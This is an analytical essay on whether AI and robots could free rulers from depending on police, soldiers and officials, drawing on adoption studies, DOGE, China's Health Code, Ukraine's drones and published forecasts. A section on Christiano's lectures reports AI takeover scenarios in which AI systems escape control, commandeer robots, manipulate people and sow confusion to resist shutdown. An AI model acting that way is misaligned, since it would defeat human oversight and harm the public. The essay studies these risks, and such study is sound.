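Engineers, like robot operators, are few enough for a ruler to screen closely and pay well, but they take longer to replace than clerks. Suppose he loses $10 million for each day a surveillance system is down. If its 100 engineers take 60 days to replace, they can demand up to $600 million, or $6 million each, before dismissing them becomes less expensive. If 10,000 clerks did the same job and took ten days to replace, they could demand up to $100 million, or $10,000 each.

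A ruler can weaken the engineers' threat by keeping a second team, much as rulers keep rival guards. A second team of 100 would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each. If it cut the wait to five days, the first team's threat would be worth only $50 million, and the second team would pay for itself if it prevented one such showdown every 11 years. The country would need 200 suitable engineers, which small states may not have. The two teams may also have studied together, which could weaken the rivalry.

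Money also doesn't stop an engineer who acts for other reasons. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave up a well-paid job to expose its surveillance in 2013. That August the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with machines, to limit the number of people with access to secrets. Outsiders can't check whether the agency did this. If it did, each of the remaining 100 or so would have become harder to replace, and perhaps more dangerous if disloyal.

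On ordinary days, a small staff can keep a large system running. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he cut its workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months, and the site kept running, though with more outages. Twitter's case doesn't show whether so small a staff could cope with an uprising, when a government wants new filters, watch lists and rules the same day and needs people who know how to change the system without breaking it.

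Belarus had something like that test in 2020, when mass protests followed a rigged presidential election. Technology workers joined the protests, and many later emigrated. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, an anonymous group of technology specialists, broke into government networks and took large amounts of police data. Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power because his police and soldiers kept obeying him and Russia supported him. The hackers could embarrass his officers by publishing their names, but they could not stop them from making arrests. If machines had been making the arrests, people with the same skills might have been able to stop them.

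## Why governments may adopt AI slowly, and when they do not

Even governments that have the machines and engineers for AI are often slow to put them to work. The US Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. If ministries and armies adopt AI at that pace, rulers will keep depending on their current supporters long after software could do those people's jobs. But some governments have put new systems into service within weeks.

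### The argument for delay

The best-known case for slow adoption is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they compare AI with electricity. They mean that it will change society over decades, because a new method has to pass through four stages:

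1. Invention: researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the method into products that do particular jobs.
3. Adoption: a person or organisation decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads, and organisations change their structure, rules and training to benefit from it.

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

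Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as which defendants will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are risky because they can pass every test and then fail in use. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. A government could make the same mistake if it trained a system to find disloyal officials on the files of officials already under investigation.

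Learning is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only gradually put them on real roads. Much office knowledge is unwritten, so each organisation may have to go through this process separately.

The argument for slow adoption does not assume that AI will stop improving, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. This helps their case, because some of their predictions about AI's abilities now look wrong. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, but by 2026 AI systems were rivalling skilled forecasters and outdoing professional canvassers. Their prediction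 of slow adoption could still be right, and the question for a ruler is how much of the delay he can remove by giving an order.

### Steckler's obstacles

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar argument about armed force. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler 2026) responds to fears that rogue AI will overthrow governments. The obstacles it describes matter to human rulers too, because a ruler who wanted to do without soldiers would also need an army that runs on machines.

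The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is kept locked up and offline. Steckler, who once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and vehicles, says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the internet and the power grid. Someone also has to switch on a small drone or load a larger one onto its catapult. An army would therefore have to replace much of its equipment before software could command it.

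Steckler's longer study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), gives examples of what slows that replacement:

- Procurement: a 2023 programme called Replicator aimed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, mostly a model that costs about $100,000 each. It had no budget of its own, so it had to go through the armed services' existing contracts.
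- Testing: the Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy awarded the contract in 2012. The Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024.
- Logistics: in Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones are scarce and break after about 20 launches.
- Integration: the Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle.
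- Human approval: American pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire. In Afghanistan in the late 2010s they could wait an hour.

Such delays have happened before. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) recalls that laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam but became central to American operations only much later, because of long tests, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine.

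The Shadow programme also shows how an order to automate can produce false reports. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept publishing papers that praised the pairing and rewarded units that persisted with it. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea. A ruler who demands machines may be told that they are working when his officers are not using them.

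Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable and bases his argument on their combined effect. If a government had an even and independent chance of overcoming each of five obstacles, it would overcome all five only about 3% of the time. But the chances are not independent, because a government determined enough to remove one obstacle will probably try to remove the next. His examples also come from an army that has to fight all over the world. A ruler who wanted machines to guard his palace would need far fewer of them, and his engineers could map the site in advance.

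### The Department of Government Efficiency

The United States has tested how far a determined leader can push past such obstacles in civilian offices. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, with Elon Musk as its public face. DOGE aimed to cut staff and spending, and its members tried to use AI for part of the work.

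At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used a language model to pick out contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the program read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of these by June 2025. The *Washington Post* described another tool meant to help abolish half of about 200,000 federal rules. The housing department used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. Repealing a rule usually still requires public notice and comment, and opponents can then sue.

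The staff cuts went much further than the automation. The government's personnel office said that about 317,000 employees left in 2025 and 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce. Many resigned in exchange for months of paid leave. Some agencies soon tried to bring people back. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons dismissed about 300 employees in February and reversed most of the dismissals within days. In June the health department reinstated more than 450 people at its disease-control agency, and in September the agency that manages federal buildings asked hundreds to return.

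Courts delayed the cuts more than they stopped them, and the delays hurt the people who objected as well as the government. In March two federal judges ordered agencies to reinstate thousands of recently hired employees, but higher courts suspended both orders in April. In June the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block on DOGE's access to Social Security records, and in July it allowed planning for mass layoffs to continue. In September one of the two judges ruled that the government had directed the dismissals unlawfully, but he did not order it to rehire the workers, many of whom had found other jobs by then.

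AI took over some drafting, summarising, searching and sorting, but no agency has publicly shown that AI took over the jobs of the people who left. Their work fell to colleagues or went undone. The tax agency lost about a quarter of its staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the AI boom would help keep up collections. By August the agency was asking some employees to stay after they had agreed to resign. In November the head of the personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, eight months before its mandate was due to end.

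Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted most of this, although DOGE is a weak test of how much a government could automate if that were its main goal. The episode is less encouraging for anyone who counts on officials to obstruct a ruler, because the administration removed a tenth of its officials in a year. Some of those who left were people it needed to build the software. In February 2025, 21 technologists resigned together from the office that DOGE had taken over and wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems.

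### How fast use spreads

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and two years later slightly under 10% did. When the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, nearly a fifth said yes, so the measured rate depends heavily on how the question defines use.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

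The Pentagon has the fastest measured adoption of AI in government. Its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened 54 days after the order to build it, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank. By August 2026 the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of people in the armed services and defence agencies. But those users had processed only about 11 million documents, an average of six or seven each. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that the Pentagon has removed many barriers to AI, but that use will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless the department also develops its policies, workforce and infrastructure.

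A ruler can give a million officials a chatbot in two months, but he depends on fewer officials only when an office can close a position because of the chatbot.

### China's Health Code

China's Health Code spread faster than any of these systems and could restrict people much more. Hangzhou, where the technology company Alibaba is based, introduced it on 11 February 2020, less than three weeks after the government locked down Wuhan. Cities across China had versions of it within weeks. An app showed each person a green, yellow or red code, based on data such as where they had been and whom they had met. A red code could confine someone to their home.

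Because of the emergency, there were few objections, but China could also move quickly because most adults already had smartphones and payment apps tied to their identity, and telephone companies recorded where phones had been. The health code mostly applied simple rules to these records. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the technologies it relied on had finished spreading years earlier, so the government only had to connect them.

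People enforced it throughout. Guards at stations, shops and housing compounds checked the screens, health workers took the swabs, and neighbourhood workers kept people inside and brought them food. A red code would have had little effect if the guards had stopped checking.

In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors tried to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest in June, many found that their Covid health codes had turned red. City investigators later said that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, and the city punished five officials. The misuse required no new law, purchase or testing. Slow adoption can protect people until a system is running, but after that a few officials can put it to a new use within days.

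The red codes kept depositors away for only a few weeks. On 10 July about 1,000 of them gathered outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away. On 7 December, after the White Paper protests and under growing economic strain, the national government stopped requiring the code in most public places. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that the code's mistakes and the lack of any workable appeal had added to public anger. The emergency had allowed the government to impose the system quickly, but it could not make people put up with the system indefinitely.

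### Ukraine's drone procurement

Ukraine also shortened the time its army takes to approve weapons. Before 2022, testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average. Steckler reports that it now takes as little as two weeks, because many drones are cheap enough to throw away if they fail. Brave1, a government-backed body that supports defence technology, invites foreign companies to test their products at the front without waiting months for permits.

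Even Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones, and later drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, partly because they looked unsophisticated. The leaders accepted the drones when front-line units were losing ground without them.

Even with faster approval, training, software and the supply of parts cause delays. A drone may be ready for use in two weeks, but soldiers say its pilot needs about three months of training to be minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Engineers spend hours getting new software to work on each type of drone, and manufacturers still depend on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them.

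Ukrainian soldiers also wanted the drones and robots, because these machines keep them alive. They reported faults and suggested changes, which made short tests worthwhile. A ruler replacing his police with robots couldn't expect the police to help in the same way.

### Emergencies and rivalry

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, thinks the Ukrainian case is typical of armies. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), he notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception. He expects it to spread faster because armies fear falling behind their rivals, other people suffer from their mistakes, and secrecy hides those mistakes from critics. The Pentagon's AI strategy states that "speed wins", and units whose exercises don't make meaningful use of AI may have their resources reviewed.

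The second reason applies well beyond armies. A hospital is cautious about a faulty diagnostic tool partly because patients can sue. A ruler with obedient courts doesn't have to worry about lawsuits, so he could let a scheme like Robodebt run for years. But a faulty armed robot could kill him, so he may be slow to automate his own guards even if he automates the welfare office recklessly.

Rivalry with China has not yet made AI a large part of American military spending. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for about 1% of the American defence budget. He thinks the two countries are competing to adopt the technology rather than engaging in an arms race.

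Wartime adoption can also speed up one task without speeding up the whole operation. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets American staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran in 2026, the military struck about 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. Commanders may not have wanted to strike more, but if they had, they would have run short of aircraft, munitions and crews long before they reached the software's limit.

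A small group planning a coup could avoid many of these delays. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They are discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but plotters could also forge orders or hack a television station at once. But if they wanted robots to hold a capital, somebody, most likely the army, would first have to build and supply the robots.

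### When the objectors leave

Much of the delay in government comes from officials who object. Suppose a system needs the approval of ten offices in turn, and an office takes one month if it is willing and six if it objects. If five object, approval takes 35 months. If the ruler replaces the heads of those five offices with willing ones, it takes ten. If the new system then does the work of three of the offices, the next system needs only seven approvals, and each further replacement leaves fewer officials who can block the system after it.

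Past delays are a poor guide to future ones because they happened in governments where most objectors kept their jobs, including the local officials who switched off China's Zero Trust system.

But some objections are accurate warnings. In the example, suppose that installing the system, repairing its data and training its users take another 18 months. Replacing the five objectors cuts the total from 53 months to 28, but further dismissals can't shorten it and could lengthen it. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%, and its civilian workforce shrank by about 8% that year. Steckler expects that skimping on tests will either endanger soldiers or leave them with weapons they refuse to use. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

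The table lists Steckler's eight types of barrier. The second column roughly follows his view of how a total war would affect each one, and the third gives the likely effect of a purge.

| Barrier | In a total war | If a ruler removes objectors | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political: budgets, lobbies, public opposition | Falls early | Mostly falls | Little |
| Bureaucratic: contracts and procedures | Falls early | Mostly falls | The loss of experienced staff |
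| Cultural: habits and careers | Falls once old methods fail | Partly falls | Distrust among those who use the machines |
| Oversight: human approval | Becomes faster | Falls if the ruler accepts more mistakes | The ruler's own wish for control |
| Testing | Becomes faster, especially for cheap systems | Falls on paper | Faults that appear in use |
| Technical | Eases with money and talent | Stays | Poor data, unfamiliar conditions, weak onboard computers |
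| Industrial | Eases slowly | Stays | Shortages of chips, batteries and rare earths |
| Integration | Eases slowly | Stays or grows | Training, repairs, old equipment and records |

The obstacles in the last three rows are largely physical or technical. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, because a cheap drone can't carry a large computer and its battery. More money may solve this, but replacing sceptical officers will not. Training also takes time, even when everyone agrees. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighter jets, and pilots soon began training, but the first aircraft arrived only in August 2024.

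Office software faces much less of this delay, since it needs no new factories or spare parts. But a ministry's old databases and unwritten rules would still slow its adoption after everyone who objected to it had left, and those who left might include the people who understood the rules.

A ruler who dismisses objectors early also has to manage without them until the AI works. American agencies could ask the people they had dismissed to come back. In May 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq disbanded the Iraqi army before it had a replacement. Hundreds of thousands of men lost their jobs, and some joined the insurgency.

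## How soon: published forecasts and how the pillars depend on one another

A ruler may dismiss people before their replacements work, as the occupiers of Iraq did in 2003. To avoid that mistake with AI, he would need to know when his government could survive if its police or officials refused to work. Almost no published forecast estimates that date. Forecasters instead estimate when a machine will pass a test, when it will do a job more cheaply than a person, or how many people will use it, and these estimates address his question only indirectly.

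### Coding, research and office work

The best-known forecast about programmers and researchers is the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. The scenario assumes that automated research speeds up further research, and that chip shortages and slow experiments don't cancel the gain. When it appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for superintelligence was 2027. He later moved it to 2029 and put the chance of a long plateau at 10–20%, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him.

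Panels of forecasters have erred in the other direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, two companies announced that their AI systems had reached that standard. In 2025, the median member of a standing expert panel that the institute set up after the tournament expected generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That forecast counts hours in which somebody uses AI, so a civil service could reach 18% without losing any officials.

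Forecasts of job losses bear more directly on substitution. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two". A 2016 study for the OECD, which assessed the separate tasks within each job, put the figure at 9%. By 2023 the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013. Frey and Osborne's forecast is hard to test because its timing is vague and it estimated which jobs machines could do, without predicting whether employers would automate them. Amodei's warning of May 2025 is easier to check because he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

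Tests suggest that AI's ability, at least, is improving quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a lecture in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. He said AI systems could now do around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. But like the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test, these jobs come already defined, which seldom happens in a ministry.

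### Robots and weapons

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outdo people at particular tasks. The median answers were 2026 for writing a high-school essay and 2027 for driving a lorry. Chatbots were writing good school essays by 2023. Driverless lorries exist, but on only a few routes.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than what the forecasters know. When Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median date by which machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. An occupation is presumably just a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A ruler couldn't plan around either date, because they are so far apart and because Grace's team told researchers to consider only whether such machines were feasible and to ignore adoption.

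Forecasts that include physical work have also moved later. A Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will appear requires the system to pass both mental tests and a robotics test, assembling a complicated model car. In February 2025 the forecasters' median was mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. By July 2026 it was October 2032, although language models had improved a great deal in between. The same paper gives a reason to expect physical work to lag. AI should speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Developing a robot hand takes such experiments, because it has to be tested on real objects and will break some of them.

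Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published dated predictions in 2018 and scores them every year. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. Elon Musk is much more optimistic. In 2024 he said that more than 1,000 of Tesla's humanoid robots would be working in its factories in 2025, but in January 2026 he told investors that they were not yet doing a material amount of work there. Both men sell robots, and Brooks's latest company makes wheeled ones, so he has some reason to play down humanoids.

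In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the aircraft for striking deep in enemy territory should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The military missed both targets. In 2024 Mark Milley, who had recently retired as the country's most senior officer, guessed that a quarter to a third of the American military would be robotic in 10 to 15 years. That is a similar fraction to the one Congress set, but with a date about 20 years later. AI researchers wrote in a 2015 open letter that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Their forecast has held up better, because terminal guidance now lets drones finish an attack alone. But it was about weapons that choose and hit targets, which takes far less than keeping order in a city. Dated forecasts of a robot that can arrest somebody are hard to find.

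### The chance that fewer than 25 people take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forum post from 26 November 2026 that links to Forethought's newsletter, is the closest thing to a forecast of political substitution. It gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. No ruler has ever managed with a winning coalition that small, and this group would have to do without the willing help of nearly everybody else.

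The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI reliably obeys whoever controls it. If there is a 50% chance that both happen, the estimate implies about 11.5 percentage points of risk from this source, plus whatever risk remains if either condition fails. The two assumptions also leave few of a ruler's questions open, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys could presumably run the ministries and design the robots.

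According to the post, most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler doesn't first have to win over the army and police, since he already has them. In the other, the elected head of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. This partnership may rank so high because the leader has lawful command of the army but no advanced AI of his own, and the company has advanced AI but no army.

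Routes in which only a company's leader takes power add up to about 8%. The main obstacle is the company's home government, which can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. This argument assumes that the government's pillars are still in place. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models worked because the company obeyed a letter backed by courts and police. If the government had already moved its police work to the company's systems, the obstacle would be much smaller.

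### Whether such numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a similar kind of number as a basis for policy. They wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and republished it in 2026, arguing that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, by deducing it from a theory, or by offering a personal judgement. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past impacts and physics. Human extinction by AI has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a percentage only makes a guess look like a measurement.

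They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their essay is about extinction and predates the Forethought post. Part of the post's subject does have a history, since scholars have counted hundreds of coups and popular uprisings. But the plotters in all of those cases needed soldiers who would obey, and the post concerns a world where they might not need them. Past coups therefore provide little evidence about that change.

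The post's author gives wide ranges and says that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can make a forecaster's opinions consistent without making them accurate. For example, if a route to power has four steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the whole route has about a 6% chance. If each step has a 70% chance, the whole route has about a 24% chance. Few people could tell from experience whether 50% or 70% is the better estimate for each step, yet the second gives a result about four times as high.

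The ranking of the routes may be more reliable than the 23% total, because people can use evidence to argue about whether a government can stop a company more easily than a company can stop a government, without relying on that figure. How much the total matters also depends on what someone wants to use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of burdensome measures, such as restricting the release of open models, which a government would have to justify to the people who lose by them. Buying military AI from several suppliers is a good idea even if the chance of a coup is tiny, since it also protects an army from one supplier's faults.

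### Christiano's lectures on drones, robots and persuasion

Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, speaking for himself and not for the foundation. His central claim was that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. By a takeover he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, could stop them, so a ruler would lose control too.

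Christiano agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that any figure is a subjective opinion, and he said that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar events to consult. He still thinks governments should act immediately. He would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't build it that fast.

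His figures also changed quickly. Infobae reports that in September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and a 15% chance within three years. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel's summary (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These forecasts don't contradict each other, because an AI could have that power without escaping human control. But he had also become more alarmed, partly because of how much AI achieved in mathematics in October. In two months, his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he called low-confidence.

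The second lecture considers what AI systems could use against governments. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new kinds of weapon, and commandeering robots and other infrastructure. AI systems could commandeer only robots that somebody else had built and charged. Few such robots would exist within a year, and Ukraine's ground robots show how soon they need attention. Factories could make many more over the four years in which Christiano thinks billions of very capable AI systems could appear.

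Persuasion by AI doesn't depend on building factories. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano as saying that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, officials abusing it or technology companies had caused the trouble. The effects in the British persuasion experiments had mostly faded months later, but someone trying to keep an army in its barracks needs them to last only a night or two.

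So even the machines in Christiano's account would benefit from human help, at least at first, for the reasons Sharp gave about rulers. The confusion Christiano describes would also help a human plotter, since a general who claimed to be shutting down a rogue AI would give undecided officers a respectable reason to wait.

### How a dependence comes back somewhere else

Most forecasts treat each kind of work separately, but a government needs them all at once, and they rely on one another. A ministry that replaces 1,000 clerks with AI agents now needs data-centre technicians, the crews who keep electricity flowing to the data centre, and the suppliers of the model and the chips. A force of robots needs factories, and the factories need parts, power and lorries. Each replacement may leave the ruler with fewer people to please, but some of them will be people he never had to consider before.

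They may also be people outside his reach. In April 2025 China, which makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, began requiring export licences for some of them. Musk said that this affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, which uses such magnets in its joints, and that China wanted assurance that the magnets would not be used in weapons. A ruler who replaced conscripts with robots would worry less about the conscripts' parents and more about whether another country would restrict exports of the parts.

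Automation can also make pillars fail together. When Norway's teachers refused to cooperate in 1942, the police and the tax office kept working. If one group of data centres handled payroll, tax, censorship and camera feeds, the people running those centres could stop all four.

Spain and Portugal had a mild version of this on 28 April 2025, when both countries lost power within seconds. Trains stopped, card payments and traffic lights failed, and mobile networks went down as their batteries emptied. Nobody had refused to work, and most people had power again by the next morning. Spain's interior ministry put 30,000 police on duty, and officers directed traffic by hand. The government could use people in place of the machines because it still employed them. Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid engineers have to plan for restarting them after a blackout. Spain used hydroelectric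 plants and power from France and Morocco. A ruler whose robots guarded the power stations that charged them would need a similar way to restart, and neighbouring governments might not want to help him.

Replacing the people in one pillar can weaken those in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressures in the economy, the state and culture feed one another. A country might try to protect workers by law, but companies that profit from replacing them will spend some of that profit to change the law and public opinion. Germany's unions helped save an elected government in 1920 because their members could stop the trains. A union whose members had already lost their jobs could not do the same for the officials who were next to be replaced.

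### Enough to outlast a refusal

A ruler could do without people before automation is complete, because he only has to outlast them. The average level of automation can overstate how close he is to that point, because one task that still needs people can stop everything else, as with the grid repairers in the strike example.

Suppose machines do a share *a* of the work in some function, and a share *s* of its staff keep working during a mass refusal. If the machines keep running, output is

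*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

of the normal level. The ruler survives if every function stays above the minimum he needs. The table gives two invented countries where one worker in five stays loyal, so *s* is 20%.

| Function | Minimum output needed | Country A: work done by machines | Country A: output in a refusal | Country B: work done by machines | Country B: output in a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
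| Electricity | 60% | 70% | 76% | 50% | 60% |
| Data centres | 60% | 85% | 88% | 50% | 60% |
| Pay and records | 50% | 90% | 92% | 50% | 60% |
| Surveillance and censorship | 50% | 80% | 84% | 50% | 60% |
| Control of the streets | 40% | 10% | 28% | 50% | 60% |

Country A has automated 67% of this work on average and Country B only 50%, yet A's ruler falls and B's survives, because A's police can supply only 28% of normal strength when he needs 40%. A's ruler could reach 40% by raising the machines' share of police work from 10% to 25% or, with no new machines, by persuading a third of his police to stay instead of a fifth. Bonuses for one policeman in seven or eight would probably cost much less than the robots, and he could pay them within a week.

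The functions also depend on one another. Suppose Country A's electricity company had exaggerated its automation, and machines really do only 30% of its work. Output in a refusal would then be 44%. If everyone received the same share of the remaining power, the data centres, the pay office and the surveillance system would all drop to 44% and miss their minimums. A ruler would send power to his data centres first, since they use only part of the supply. That would keep his offices running, but more homes would lose power, and more people would have a reason to protest.

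The minimum a ruler must automate depends on how long people hold out. During a week-long uprising, control of the streets matters within hours and the robot factory hardly matters. Over several years the robots wear out, and the factory and its foreign suppliers become as necessary as the police. So a ruler could become able to survive a month of refusal long before he could govern permanently without willing people. That means a forecast date such as 2047 for machines that can do every task may be too late to serve as a warning that he can survive a short refusal, while a high score on freelance office jobs may be too early.

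No forecaster can predict *s*, and the ruler won't know it until the day arrives. It also depends partly on what the police believe about the robots. If they think the robots can hold the city without them, refusing looks pointless and dangerous, and more of them will stay at their posts. In Country A, a belief that kept 35% of the police at work would raise output to 41.5%, just above the minimum, even though the robots were doing only a tenth of the job. That belief could collapse in an evening if a crowd tipped over a robot and went unpunished.
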